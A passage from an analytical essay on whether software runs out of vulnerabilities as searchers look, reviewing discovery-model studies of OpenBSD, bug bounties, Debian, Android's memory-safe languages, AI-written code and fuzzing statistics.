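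If the total effort doubles every year, the yearly count stays constant while the doubling lasts, and a Laplace test would find no trend. If attention rises and then shifts to a newer product, the running total follows an S-shaped curve. The logistic curve would fit it well but give a wrong estimate of the total number of flaws. In the last row of the table, searchers find only one flaw in the fourth year, though hundreds remain in the program.

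So the failure of k/t in months since release neither refutes nor supports the 1/t law in hours of search, because that law can fit almost any monthly record when the search effort is unknown.

Researchers have tried to find a substitute for the missing hours. Alhazmi and Malaiya built another model that measures effort by how many computers run a system and for how long. They report that it fitted very well, though the data are hard to collect. Ozment objected that nobody has shown usage to be a suitable proxy. Vulnerability hunters may choose programs that are fashionable among their friends or in the news, so the ratio of hunters to users can differ between programs and change over time. A novice and an expert can also get very different results from a week on the same program. In 2005 Ozment had suggested counting the people who post to security mailing lists, which would at least show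 whether twice as many were searching in 2000 as in 1998.

### Counting and dating a discovery

The other half of the record, the count of discoveries, is less reliable than it looks because it depends on what counts as one vulnerability. If a programmer copies a faulty line into a second part of a program, that could count as one vulnerability or two. Ozment (2007) argues for counting two. Nguyen and Massacci found that one memory flaw in Firefox 13 has one entry in Mozilla's security advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the US National Vulnerability Database.

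In the OpenBSD study, whether any model was usable depended on how Ozment counted flaws. Outside suppliers wrote some of the software in OpenBSD, and they often released a single update that fixed several flaws they had kept secret. Sometimes one person found several related flaws at once. When Ozment counted each such group as a single discovery, he had 68 data points and three usable models. When he counted every flaw separately, he had 79 data points and all seven models failed.

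He had expected this, because the models assume that each discovery is independent of the others, and someone who has just found one badly written routine knows where to look next. Discoveries can also cluster across the whole industry. When researchers discover a new class of mistake, such as integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space that holds it, they search old code and find many examples in a short time, causing a spike in the record that no smooth curve predicts. In 2007 Ozment concluded that researchers should test the data for independence before fitting a curve, and that most studies of vulnerabilities had not done so.

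The dates are also approximate. Ozment lists seven events in the life of a vulnerability, from the day someone adds the faulty code to the day someone releases an automated attack. A discovery curve needs the date when a person first detects the flaw, but databases usually record only when that person told the software's maker or when the public heard. As Ozment points out, "vulnerability discovery models" have really been models of reporting, so they leave out discoveries that attackers keep secret.

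Finally, most of the curves assume that the program does not change. Ozment dealt with this by tracing the age of each flaw, but few others did. Nguyen and Massacci report that each Firefox version's code can differ by 30% or more from the previous version's, and that the combined vulnerability records of two versions show a trend that neither shows alone.

Fixes are easier to date than discoveries, because a code repository records when programmers made each change. Neuhaus and Plattner, whose study of Mozilla, Apache httpd and Tomcat was discussed earlier, also tested whether the gaps between successive fixes grow as a power of the number of fixes so far. They borrowed the idea from a study of insurgent attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the time between fatal days followed such a law. They found no such pattern in the software. The p-values were 0.37 for Mozilla, 0.38 for httpd and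 0.07 for Tomcat, and the fitted line accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in the first two and about 8% in the third. The trend is so faint that they describe the gaps as growing in one part of the paper and shrinking in another.

This result is weaker evidence against the 1/t law than it may seem. Under that law the number of flaws found grows as the logarithm of effort, so the gap between finds grows exponentially with the number found, not as a power of it. A power law in the gaps would point to an α below 1. For example, if the rate falls as t^(−0.5), the gaps grow in proportion to the number of finds. Still, any steady decline in discovery ought to lengthen the gaps, and Neuhaus and Plattner found no general fall in the rate of fixing. The rate was roughly constant for httpd from 2007 and rose for Tomcat. It dropped by 93% for Mozilla, but the developers had been moving their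 work to a different repository.

The gaps between fixes are a poor measure of discovery in this study. Neuhaus and Plattner counted each change to the code as a fix, and 14 of Tomcat's 21 vulnerabilities took two changes because programmers repaired two versions of the product separately. In one case the two changes were about 90 seconds apart. One Mozilla advisory, a catch-all for crashes caused by memory corruption, accounted for 85 changes. Unlike Ozment, Neuhaus and Plattner also included flaws that arrived with new code, so a steady rate of fixing could mean that programmers were adding vulnerabilities as fast as they removed them.

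### Bug bounties and the exponent of 0.40

A bug bounty program pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Its clear starting date and record of each payment make it a better place to look for a decline than a general database. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, collected the awards of 35 public programs on HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many organisations. They scaled the counts to make large and small programs comparable, took the median across programs at each age, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. Awards fell as t^(−0.40), with a standard error of about 0.04, and the line accounted for 79% of the variation.

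This is the clearest decline in any of these records, but it is much slower than 1/t. If awards fell as 1/t, the hundredth week would have a hundredth of the first week's awards, but with an exponent of 0.40 it has about a sixth. Individual programs varied widely. Twitter's awards came at an almost constant rate, while those of the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after the launch.

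The figure of 0.40 does not directly measure α, because t here is weeks since launch, not search effort, and researchers leave programs. Maillart and colleagues found that for a single researcher in a single program, the chance of reaching the k-th find falls as k^(−1.85), while the cumulative reward rises only as k^(1.40). The expected payoff therefore shrinks the longer the researcher stays, which gives them a reason to leave. For a researcher who works across all programs, the expected payoff grows slightly. In the simplest version of their analysis, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing program.

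One might guess that a true 1/t law is hiding behind these departures. The algebra goes the other way. Suppose the hours that researchers spend each week fall as t^(−b), where b is some number between 0 and 1. Their total effort then grows as t^(1−b). If the number of finds per hour falls as the total effort to the power −α, the number of finds per week falls with the exponent

1 − (1 − α)(1 − b).

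If nobody leaves, b is 0 and the exponent is α. If people do leave, their absence causes part of the weekly decline in awards, so flaws must be running out more slowly than the awards are declining. An observed exponent of 0.40 would mean that α is 0.25 if b is 0.2, and 0 if b is 0.4. When α is 0, an hour of search still finds as many flaws as it did at the start, and awards decline only because fewer hours go into searching. When α is 1, the exponent is 1 for every b, so departures of this kind can't lower the exponent of a 1/t law to 0.40.

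Other things can explain why the awards fall more slowly than 1/t. If new researchers keep arriving, or if rising rewards persuade people to search harder, b is negative and α is greater than 0.40. Bugs found later did earn more on average. Websites also change constantly, and flaws in new code would keep the awards up however fast the old ones ran out. If a program's own staff searched thoroughly before launch, it has a head start like the one in Musa's model. A 1/t curve with a head start of 18 weeks falls by a factor of about six between the first week and the hundredth, as t^(−0.40) does. But it falls more gently at first, and Maillart and colleagues describe a sharp peak soon after launch, so the power law seems to describe the early decline better.

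They suggest that the difference between 0.40 and 1 may come from delays and priorities in human work, which often produce slow declines of this sort. They also stress that a program can still contain bugs after a researcher has run out of ideas. The number of bugs found rose by a factor of about 2.1 for each doubling in the number of researchers. They take this as support for Brady and colleagues' idea that every tester brings a different environment and so reaches different flaws. But larger and buggier sites may also attract more people, and the data can't separate these explanations because the study could not observe the hours spent.

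The curve may not even be a power law. HackerOne opened in December 2013 and Maillart and colleagues plot its activity only to February 2016, so the programs' ages in weeks span barely two powers of ten. In a footnote about a different pattern, bursts of fixes, Neuhaus and Plattner warn that a straight line on logarithmic axes can mislead. Estimates made this way can have large biases, and even with plenty of data a power law is very hard to tell from other heavy-tailed distributions such as the log-normal, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. For the bounty programs, the safe conclusion is that awards fell slowly and kept coming. That is compatible with an α of 1 only if rising effort, new code or earlier testing kept the awards from falling faster.

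### Recent models

More recent work seems to have turned away from testing the 1/t curve. *Forecasting the risk of software choices* (2024) measures the days between the release of a software library, a package of code that other programs use, and the public disclosure of a vulnerability in it. It then smooths the observed delays to estimate the chance of a disclosure by any given age, without assuming a formula. This avoids choosing the wrong curve, but the method still counts days and not how much people have searched, so a library that nobody examines looks as safe as one that many people have examined without finding a vulnerability.

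*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) does include search effort in its model. The discovery rate is the number of latent vulnerabilities multiplied by one factor for scanning, testing and researchers' attention and another for the speed-up from AI. New code adds new vulnerabilities. But the paper assumes that every latent flaw in a given system has the same chance of discovery, as in the uniform program, which rules out the heavy tail.

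Some of the argument still rests on calendar records. Rescorla found that the count of vulnerabilities in two web servers grew roughly linearly, which *Vulnerability Abundance* describes as consistent with a dense population that searching does not deplete. A finite program also gives a linear count as long as the total effort on it doubles every year.

The 2026 records show how quickly search conditions can change. Lbath and colleagues, who found that disclosures more than doubled, also count 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that name an AI system as the finder, compared with 268 in all of 2025. These made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of all records in each quarter. We can't tell from them how much of the doubling came from AI, because people can use AI tools without crediting them and nobody has published the hours or computing cost behind the other 97%.

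## Does code run out of vulnerabilities as it ages?

Testing whether searching uses up vulnerabilities requires following the same code for years. A product's yearly count of newly reported flaws is not enough, because programmers change the code with every release, and a flaw reported in 2003 may have been introduced in 1996 or a month earlier. Several groups of researchers have tried to separate old code from new, but they disagree about what happens to the old code.

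### Is it worth finding the holes?

The dispute began in 2004 with Eric Rescorla, who in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* questioned whether the work of finding and publishing vulnerabilities pays for itself. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the maker publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Call the cost of those intrusions C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is some chance p that an attacker will find the flaw independently. Attackers would then use it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before the public found out and the same C_pub followed. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected cost of intrusions only if

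p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 91%.

Rescorla argued that p depends on the supply of flaws. He assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next, as in the uniform program. If searchers find only a small share of the flaws during a product's life, two of them are unlikely to find the same one. If the supply is practically inexhaustible, p is close to zero and publishing only helps attackers. So he looked for signs that the supply was shrinking.

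His data came from the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a NIST vulnerability index that later became the National Vulnerability Database. He picked four operating systems with little code in common and counted the flaws reported in each quarter after release. The half-lives in the table come from the exponential curves he fitted.

| System | Release | Flaws | Fitted half-life | p-value of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
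| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | no fit possible | – |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | 8.4 years | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | 2.1 years | 0.29 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | 1.7 years | 0.33 |

None of the declines is statistically significant. Rescorla then grouped flaws from many programs by the year in which they first appeared in a release. Of the four groups, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 flaws showed a clear decline in discoveries. When he combined all 1,391 datable flaws, discoveries seemed to decline with age, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, though he gives it as 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. This calculation exaggerates the decline, because programs from 2000 could not have contributed any five-year-old flaws by 2003, and he treated it as the best case for depletion.

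Even the best case did not convince Rescorla that publishing was worthwhile. On that curve, a flaw that a researcher keeps secret stays hidden for four years on average, and most people would rather suffer harm in four years than today. If harm is discounted at 3% a year, publishing is worthwhile only when a discovery by attackers does at least 12% more damage than a discovery by defenders. At 12% a year, it has to do at least 52% more. Rescorla doubted that the difference in damage was so large, because secret attacks tend to leak out and many machines stay unpatched for months anyway. He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to installing patches faster and recovering from attacks, though he excluded research into new classes of flaw from his argument.

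This argument depends heavily on the assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find. Rescorla granted that this was probably not quite right, and that some flaws may be obvious enough for several people to find while few of the many others are found. That describes the layered program, in which discoveries can continue at a slow, steady rate even though there is a good chance that someone else will find the flaw you have just found. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) reports non-negligible rediscovery rates.

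Rescorla's data are also weaker evidence of a constant rate than they look. Rates fell in three of the four systems, though the declines were not statistically significant. For FreeBSD, the standard error was almost as large as the estimate. He correctly wrote that he could not exclude a constant rate, but the same figures are also consistent with a half-life of two years.

### OpenBSD after seven and a half years

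In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tried to answer Rescorla with more accurate dates for when flaws entered the code. ICAT lists the versions of a program that a flaw affects, but it often leaves out old ones, so a flaw can look younger than it is. Ozment and Schechter instead traced each flaw in OpenBSD back to the release that introduced it, as Ozment had done for his 2005 study. They followed fifteen releases, from version 2.3 in May 1998 to version 3.7, and collected reports until November 2005. They called code and flaws already in version 2.3 *foundational*.

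Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD for "Milk or Wine" because its developers have always put security first. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD's security didn't improve with age, systems with less careful developers presumably wouldn't improve either. But improvement in OpenBSD doesn't imply improvement elsewhere, so a decline in its rate of vulnerability discovery is weak evidence about Windows.

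Of the 140 vulnerabilities in the study, 87 were foundational, and reports of these fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Half of the foundational vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to find, which is a lower limit because nobody knows how many remain. The Laplace test, which was inconclusive after 54 months in the 2005 study, now showed a significant decline, but only from the end of the sixth year.

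That timing explains much of the disagreement. Rescorla's records for FreeBSD and Red Hat covered about three years, and if Ozment and Schechter had stopped after three years, they would have found no significant decline either. It doesn't explain Rescorla's results for Windows NT and Solaris, which he followed for nearly seven years. He suggested that early reports for those systems rose because more people were using them, so more people were looking for flaws. Neither study could measure search effort, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledge. They also counted a supplier's bundle of fixes as one flaw, which may have made the decline they found look steeper.

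Musa's logarithmic model was the only one of seven that fitted their data acceptably. The fitted discovery rate fell from 0.051 vulnerabilities a day to 0.024, which matches a 1/t curve with a head start of about 6.7 years. On that curve, the rate would take another 14 years to halve again. They also used the model to estimate that searchers had found 67.6% of the foundational flaws, but the figure has the same weakness as the 58.4% in Ozment's earlier paper.

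Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They count 263 vulnerabilities, of which 114 became known after Ozment and Schechter's study ended. Those 114 amount to about 8 a year, compared with about 19 a year in the period that study covered, although the two teams used different lists. Shi and colleagues also collected 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020, and conclude that both products became more secure with age.

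One of their measures cannot support that conclusion. They estimate the number of latent flaws in a program at a given date by counting the flaws present then that were found later. People had eight years to find flaws present in 2012, but only one year to find those present in 2019. The estimate would therefore fall towards the end of the record even if the true number of latent flaws never changed. Mozilla's 2026 search of Firefox with an AI model found 271 more vulnerabilities, some of which may well have been there in 2020 and would have been missed by such a count.

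### Old code that people start looking at again

Debian is a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of software packages, and its security team publishes an advisory for each serious flaw. Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *M-STAR*, counted 10,747 vulnerabilities in it between 2001 and 2016, with a clear upward trend. Debian also grew enormously over those years, so they looked for a part of it that had not changed. The release called Wheezy came out in May 2013, and after that its packages received little except important repairs. The number of vulnerabilities affecting Wheezy still rose over the next four and a half years. (For one of those years the count may include flaws that affected only the next release.)

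Their study of PHP, a programming language that runs on most websites, suggests why. People reported about four vulnerabilities a quarter in version 5 in the last months before version 7 came out, and about ten a quarter afterward, though version 5's code had hardly changed. Researchers looking for mistakes in the new version had apparently found old ones instead. Of the 93 vulnerabilities that affected version 7 between January 2016 and November 2017, 78 had also been in version 5. Similarly, of the 38 flaws reported over six months in 2017 in version 8 of OpenJDK, an implementation of the Java language, 31 were also in version 6, which had entered Debian in 2008.

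Alexopoulos and colleagues compare finding vulnerabilities to cutting the tip off an iceberg, which then rises a little. The PHP case shows that the old version held many more flaws than its quiet final months suggested. But they had no measure of search effort, and they report that the worldwide count of new CVE records in 2017 was more than double that of any earlier year. Wheezy's count could therefore have risen even if people were finding fewer vulnerabilities per hour of search than before. Their later article, *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), again finds no clear evidence that the rate falls over time, even in popular and stable releases.

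New programs show the opposite pattern, with reports arriving slowly at first. Clark, Frei and colleagues, in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), compared the time from a program's release to its first published vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. The first wait would be longer in half of all cases if flaws were found at a constant rate, and in fewer than half if the easiest flaws were found quickly. Across 700 releases of 38 popular products, it was longer in 62%. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues call this slow start the *honeymoon effect*.

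They attribute the honeymoon to the time attackers need to learn how a new product works. Releases made mostly of new code had longer honeymoons than releases that reused old code, which attackers already knew. If they are right, how easy a flaw is to find depends partly on how well searchers know the product. Publication delays may also explain some of the effect. If makers usually take a month or two to publish a flaw after someone reports it, this delay lengthens the wait for the first flaw but not the gap between the first and the second. Either way, a honeymoon of a few months affects only the beginning of a curve that runs for years.

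### How old flaws are when someone fixes them

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measures how long each flaw had been in the code when programmers fixed it. It uses age instead of counting reports because a flaw's age depends less on how many people are searching than the number of reports does. The study covers 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects, mostly in C and C++.

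It is hard to establish when a flaw entered a program. One study estimated the date by averaging when programmers had last edited the lines that the fix changed and the lines around them. For 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known, this method overestimated how long the flaw had been in the code by 117 days on average. Single estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancel in groups of twenty or more.

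The average vulnerability had been in the code for 4.1 years (1,501 days), and the median was just under 3 years. The average was 2.1 years in Chromium (the browser Google Chrome is built on), 4.7 in the Linux kernel, 7.1 in the encryption library OpenSSL and 8.7 in the network tool tcpdump. An exponential curve fits the ages well up to about 11.5 years, which covers 94% of the vulnerabilities.

An exponential curve does not rule out a heavy tail, because it is fitted to the ages of discovered flaws and the tail consists mainly of undiscovered ones. The ages of discovered flaws also depend on the age of the code. A project that has existed for ten years cannot have a twenty-year-old flaw, and programmers delete or rewrite some old code before anyone finds its flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws' lifetimes closely follow the general age of a project's code, and that both have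 been increasing.

Their best evidence for depletion comes from comparing the age of flawed code with the age of the code around it. If old and new lines were equally likely to contain the next discovered flaw, the two would be the same age on average. The flawed code is younger, and in some projects the gap has been widening. Old code therefore yields fewer discoveries per line, perhaps because fewer flaws remain in it, the remaining flaws are harder to find, or people spend less time on it.

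### What new code does to the total

To compare old and new code, the following table groups the OpenBSD study's 140 vulnerabilities by the release in which developers fixed them.

| Fixed in releases | In the original code | In code added later |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.7 | 39 | 12 |
| 2.8 to 3.2 | 33 | 23 |
| 3.3 to 3.7 | 15 | 18 |

In the last five releases, new code accounted for more than half of the vulnerabilities, although 61% of the lines in version 3.7 had not changed since 1998. Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the size of a change and the number of vulnerabilities in it. Version 2.4 changed or added only 420,000 lines but introduced 14 known vulnerabilities, several of them in newly added encryption software, while version 2.8 changed about as much and introduced none.

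Developers introduce new vulnerabilities when they repair and tidy old code, as well as when they add features. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* traced 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 open-source projects back to the changes that caused them. It found that developers often introduced them during maintenance, and that half stayed unfixed for more than a year.

A small model shows how this affects the discovery rate. Suppose the makers of the layered program, which starts with 800 flaws, publish a new release after every 1,000 hours of search. Each release adds new code containing 16 flaws, two in each of the eight bands, so each addition has the same mix of flaws as the original program at a fiftieth of the size. In the model, the chance of finding a given flaw in an hour of search doesn't depend on the size of the program.

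Between the n-th release and the next one, the old code yields about 43/n flaws, following the 1/t law. In the same period, the newest addition yields 6.5 flaws in its first 1,000 hours of search, the addition before it yields 0.6 in its second 1,000 hours, and so on back to the oldest. Together, the additions yield the same number of flaws as a single addition would over n thousand hours, or about 6.5 + 0.87 × ln n.

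| After release | Found in old code | Found in new code | Total before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6.5 | 37 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 8.5 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The total drops steeply at first, as the old code's does, and then levels off at about 11 flaws per release. Removing all 800 original flaws at the start would have lowered the total after the hundredth release only from 10.9 to 10.5. The total then rises a little, because hard-to-find flaws from earlier additions accumulate and searchers find a few of them each time. It stops rising at 16, since in the long run searchers can't find more flaws than programmers add.

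A flat discovery rate therefore doesn't mean that the search is useless. After 100 releases the program has about 910 latent flaws, more than it started with, but it is also three times as large, so it has over 60% fewer flaws per line. If the searchers had used a tool 100 times as fast from the beginning, they would be finding about 15 flaws per release instead of 11, and only about 320 would be latent. The program would be safer despite the higher number of reports, and someone who counted only reports, as the Debian study did, could not tell that it was.

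The way to lower the floor is to put fewer flaws into new code. If the programmers stopped adding flaws after the hundredth release, the yield would fall from 10.9 per release to about 4.4 one release later and 2.5 after ten releases. Most of the drop comes quickly because most of the easy flaws are in the newest code.

### Android and memory-safe languages

Google has tried something close to this with Android, its operating system for phones. In C and C++, a programmer can write code that reads or writes memory it should not touch, for instance by running past the end of a list. Attackers can often use these mistakes, called *memory-safety* flaws, to take over a machine. Languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent nearly all of them by rejecting the faulty code or stopping the program when the mistake occurs. From about 2019, the Android team wrote more and more of its new code in these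 languages and left most of the old C and C++ in place.

*Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), by Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google, reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to an earlier Google post. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Vander Stoep reported that the share had fallen below 20%. He estimated that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code.

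Both results fit the model, in which the yield falls quickly once new code stops supplying easy flaws. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw in about five million lines, which the team caught before release. People have also had much less time to search the Rust code than the C and C++, but that can't explain a thousandfold difference. Rust doesn't stop a programmer from forgetting to check who is asking for a record, however, so the hotel site with the guessable booking number would be just as vulnerable in Rust.

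Vander Stoep and Rebert of Google write that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. They calculated this from vulnerability lifetimes, assuming that flaws disappear exponentially. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, as in the eleven open-source projects, the number of flaws falls by a factor of e^(5/4.1), or 3.4, in five years. The higher figure comes from the shorter lifetimes in Android and Chromium. These estimates need care because they treat old code like the uniform program, in which every flaw disappears at the same rate. In the layered program, the discovery rate falls a hundredfold between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of search, while the number of latent flaws falls only from 475 to 275. Discoveries in old code can therefore become rare while many flaws remain, and a better tool would then find many more than the lifetimes suggest.

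Leaving old code alone and writing new code safely is a good policy for Android under either assumption. Which assumption is right matters more to anyone estimating how many flaws an attacker with a better tool could still find in the old C and C++ code.

### Code that AI systems write

AI systems now write a good deal of new code, and in security tests that code has often been vulnerable. Hammond Pearce and colleagues, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), gave GitHub's Copilot 89 programming tasks in which a known type of flaw could easily occur, and about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. In a similar test of more than 100 AI models for the *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, a company that sells security testing, found that the models introduced a known type of flaw in 45% of cases. Newer and larger models did no better than older and smaller ones, although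 their code was more likely to run.

Both tests used tasks chosen because mistakes are likely in them, so ordinary AI-written code probably has a lower rate. Neither compared the AI models with human programmers on the same tasks, and the AI models in both are now out of date. In the model above, though, the floor depends on the amount of new code as well as on the flaws per line. A team that uses AI to write three times as much code, with a third fewer flaws per line, would still add twice as many flaws with each release.

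## What did fuzzing show about the cost of finding more bugs?

Records of the bugs people find include dates but not hours spent searching, so anyone who uses them to test the 1/t law has to guess how much searching was done. With fuzzing, the amount of searching can be measured directly. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to another program, counts them, and records the crashes. To test a photo viewer, for example, a fuzzer changes a few bytes at random in an ordinary JPEG file, has the viewer open the result, and repeats this, often more than a thousand times a second.

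A *black-box* fuzzer records only whether the program crashed. A *grey-box* fuzzer, such as AFL or Google's LibFuzzer, also tracks which parts of the code each input reaches and keeps any input that reaches a new part to modify further. Testers usually add a *sanitizer*, which makes the program crash as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't, because many such mistakes otherwise have no visible effect. They also need a *harness*, a short piece of code that passes each input to the function they want to test.

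### Twice the machines, half the time

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested how discoveries grow with computing power. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 open-source programs and on 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability. They also ran AFL for four days on each of five other programs and for 90 days on a sixth. Including repeats, the runs took more than four years of processor time.

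The researchers simulated 512 machines by dividing the time of every discovery by 512, which assumes that the machines instantly share whatever they learn. Under that assumption, adding machines has the same effect as running one machine for longer, but real machines would do somewhat worse.

On one machine, LibFuzzer took 5 hours and 40 minutes on average to find a set of vulnerabilities in the Google suite, and on 512 simulated machines it found the same set in under a minute. But each doubling of the machines added about the same number of new vulnerabilities as the doubling before. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Böhme and Falk conclude that finding the same vulnerabilities faster takes proportionately more machines, while finding each further one takes exponentially more.

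Both results follow from the 1/t law, under which searchers have found k·ln t flaws after search effort t. Running m machines for T hours gives t = m × T, so m machines find the same flaws as one machine in 1/m of the time. If they run as long as the one machine, they find k·ln m more flaws. Each doubling of the number of machines therefore adds about 0.69k flaws, and finding one more flaw requires e^(1/k) times as many machines.

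How fast the effort grows depends on k. If k is 1.44, each new flaw takes twice the effort of the one before. In the layered program, where k is 43, finding the next flaw adds only about 2% to the total effort so far, or 230 hours after the first 10,000. Any program that follows the 1/t law has an "exponential cost" in this sense, including one in which searchers still find a flaw every few days.

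Böhme and Falk also simulated 1,000 flaws, each with a findability of 2^(−X), where X was a random number between 0 and 32. About 31 flaws therefore fell within each twofold range of findability. This is the same even spread as in the layered program, and it produced the same straight line. They reached this explanation without citing the older work on reliability, so their experiments are separate support for it.

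The evidence is stronger for code coverage than for vulnerabilities. Most of the curves measure how much of a program the fuzzer has reached. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so the test on 263 programs counted crashed programs rather than flaws. The direct test on vulnerabilities used known flaws. With AFL, only three of the six programs gave a straight line, and the other three showed diminishing returns even for each doubling. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

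### Exponents from a black-box fuzzer

An earlier study of black-box fuzzing seems to show a much faster decline. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use it in a model of how AI might change cybersecurity. They report that the study's researchers fuzzed FFmpeg, a video and audio library, for 18 days and got 400 unique crashes. They estimate that about 36 of these were vulnerabilities, but they base this on the study's overall ratio of distinct bugs to crashes, so 36 is better read as an estimate of distinct bugs.

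Lohn and Jackson also report that the exponent was between 2 and 4 for various programs, compared with about 0.4 for bug bounties. They treat this exponent as α, a power of time. With an α of 3, which reproduces the constant they calculate for FFmpeg, the fuzzer would find only six or seven more bugs after the 18th day, however long it ran. They conclude that a black-box fuzzer stops finding new bugs within months, while human bug hunters keep finding flaws for years.

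However, the exponents in the fuzzing study describe how findability falls with a flaw's rank, from the easiest flaw to the hardest. They are not powers of time. If the exponent is 2, the tenth-easiest flaw is a hundredth as findable as the easiest. After search effort t, the fuzzer has found most flaws with a findability above 1/t. If findability falls as rank to the power −a, the number of these flaws grows as t^(1/a), and the discovery rate falls as t^(−(1 − 1/a)).

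Rank exponents of 2 and 4 in the fuzzing study therefore correspond to α values of 0.5 and 0.75. Both are below 1, so the total would not level off. With an exponent of 3, ten times the effort would raise the FFmpeg total from 36 to about 78, instead of 42 or 43. An α between 0.5 and 0.75 is also much closer to the figures of about 0.5 from IBM's mainframes and the command and control system.

These estimates are rough. Nobody knows a flaw's true rank while easier flaws may be undiscovered, so the researchers had to estimate the exponents by simulation. They also excluded nine other programs in which the fuzzer caused fewer than three crashes.

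### Flaws that turn up exactly once

If a fuzzer finds nothing for a week, the program may have no flaws, or the fuzzer may be about to find one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology to estimate how much a fuzzer is still likely to discover. Biologists sampling insects in a rainforest can't count the species they have missed, so they count the species they have caught only once. If there are many of these, the next insect has a good chance of belonging to a new species.

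In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and a species can be any behaviour of the program, such as a particular path through its code. If each input has a chance p of taking a given path, the chance that exactly one of n inputs takes it is n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). The chance that all n inputs miss it and the next one takes it is p·(1 − p)^n. For a rare path, the first chance is almost exactly n times the second. Summing over all paths gives the *Good-Turing estimate*, in which the chance that the next input takes a new path is about the number of paths taken exactly once divided by n.

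Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library used in many web browsers. These are the figures from the first day:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

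The fuzzer, AFL, had not caused a single crash. An input that exposes a new vulnerability must take a new path, but most new paths are harmless, so the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a vulnerability. After 24 hours that limit was 1 in 1.3 million. Even so, an attacker trying inputs as fast as AFL did, at about 1,400 a second, would reach a new path about every quarter of an hour.

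The number of paths taken exactly once can also be used to test the 1/t law. The number of things seen exactly once is roughly the discovery rate multiplied by t, so if the rate is k/t, that number should stay near k throughout the search. In the layered program it would be about 43 after a hundred hours or a million, provided the searchers kept counting repeat finds. On libjpeg-turbo it fell from 447 to 95 while the number of inputs doubled, so the discovery rate was falling much faster than 1/t. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths.

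The estimated total number of paths is less reliable than the estimated chance that the next input will take a new path. To estimate the total, the formula squares the number of paths taken exactly once, divides by twice the number taken exactly twice, and adds the number of paths already found. After 12 hours the estimate was about 6,370, nearly a thousand more than at the end of the week. One likely reason is that AFL changes how it chooses inputs as it finds new paths, while the formula assumes random sampling from an unchanging population. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that the errors shrank as the fuzzer tried more inputs.

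### When a fuzzer runs dry

The total of 5,408 covers only the paths that AFL could reach by making its own kinds of random changes to its starting files. A fuzzer is *saturated* when it has found nearly everything it can reach, and a program is *exhausted* when it has no flaws left. A saturated fuzzer can leave many flaws in a program because their findability for that fuzzer is zero or close to it.

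Suppose a program ignores any file that doesn't have a specific value in four particular bytes. A purely random fuzzer would need about 4.3 billion tries on average to guess the value, which would take 34 days at the speed AFL reached on libjpeg-turbo. An eight-byte value would take about 400 million years. A tool that can read the value from the code gets past the check on its first try. A fuzzer also can't find flaws in functions that no harness calls, or flaws that don't cause a crash. For example, it could try every possible booking number on the hotel's website and print thousands of strangers' passport details without recording a flaw, because nothing crashed.

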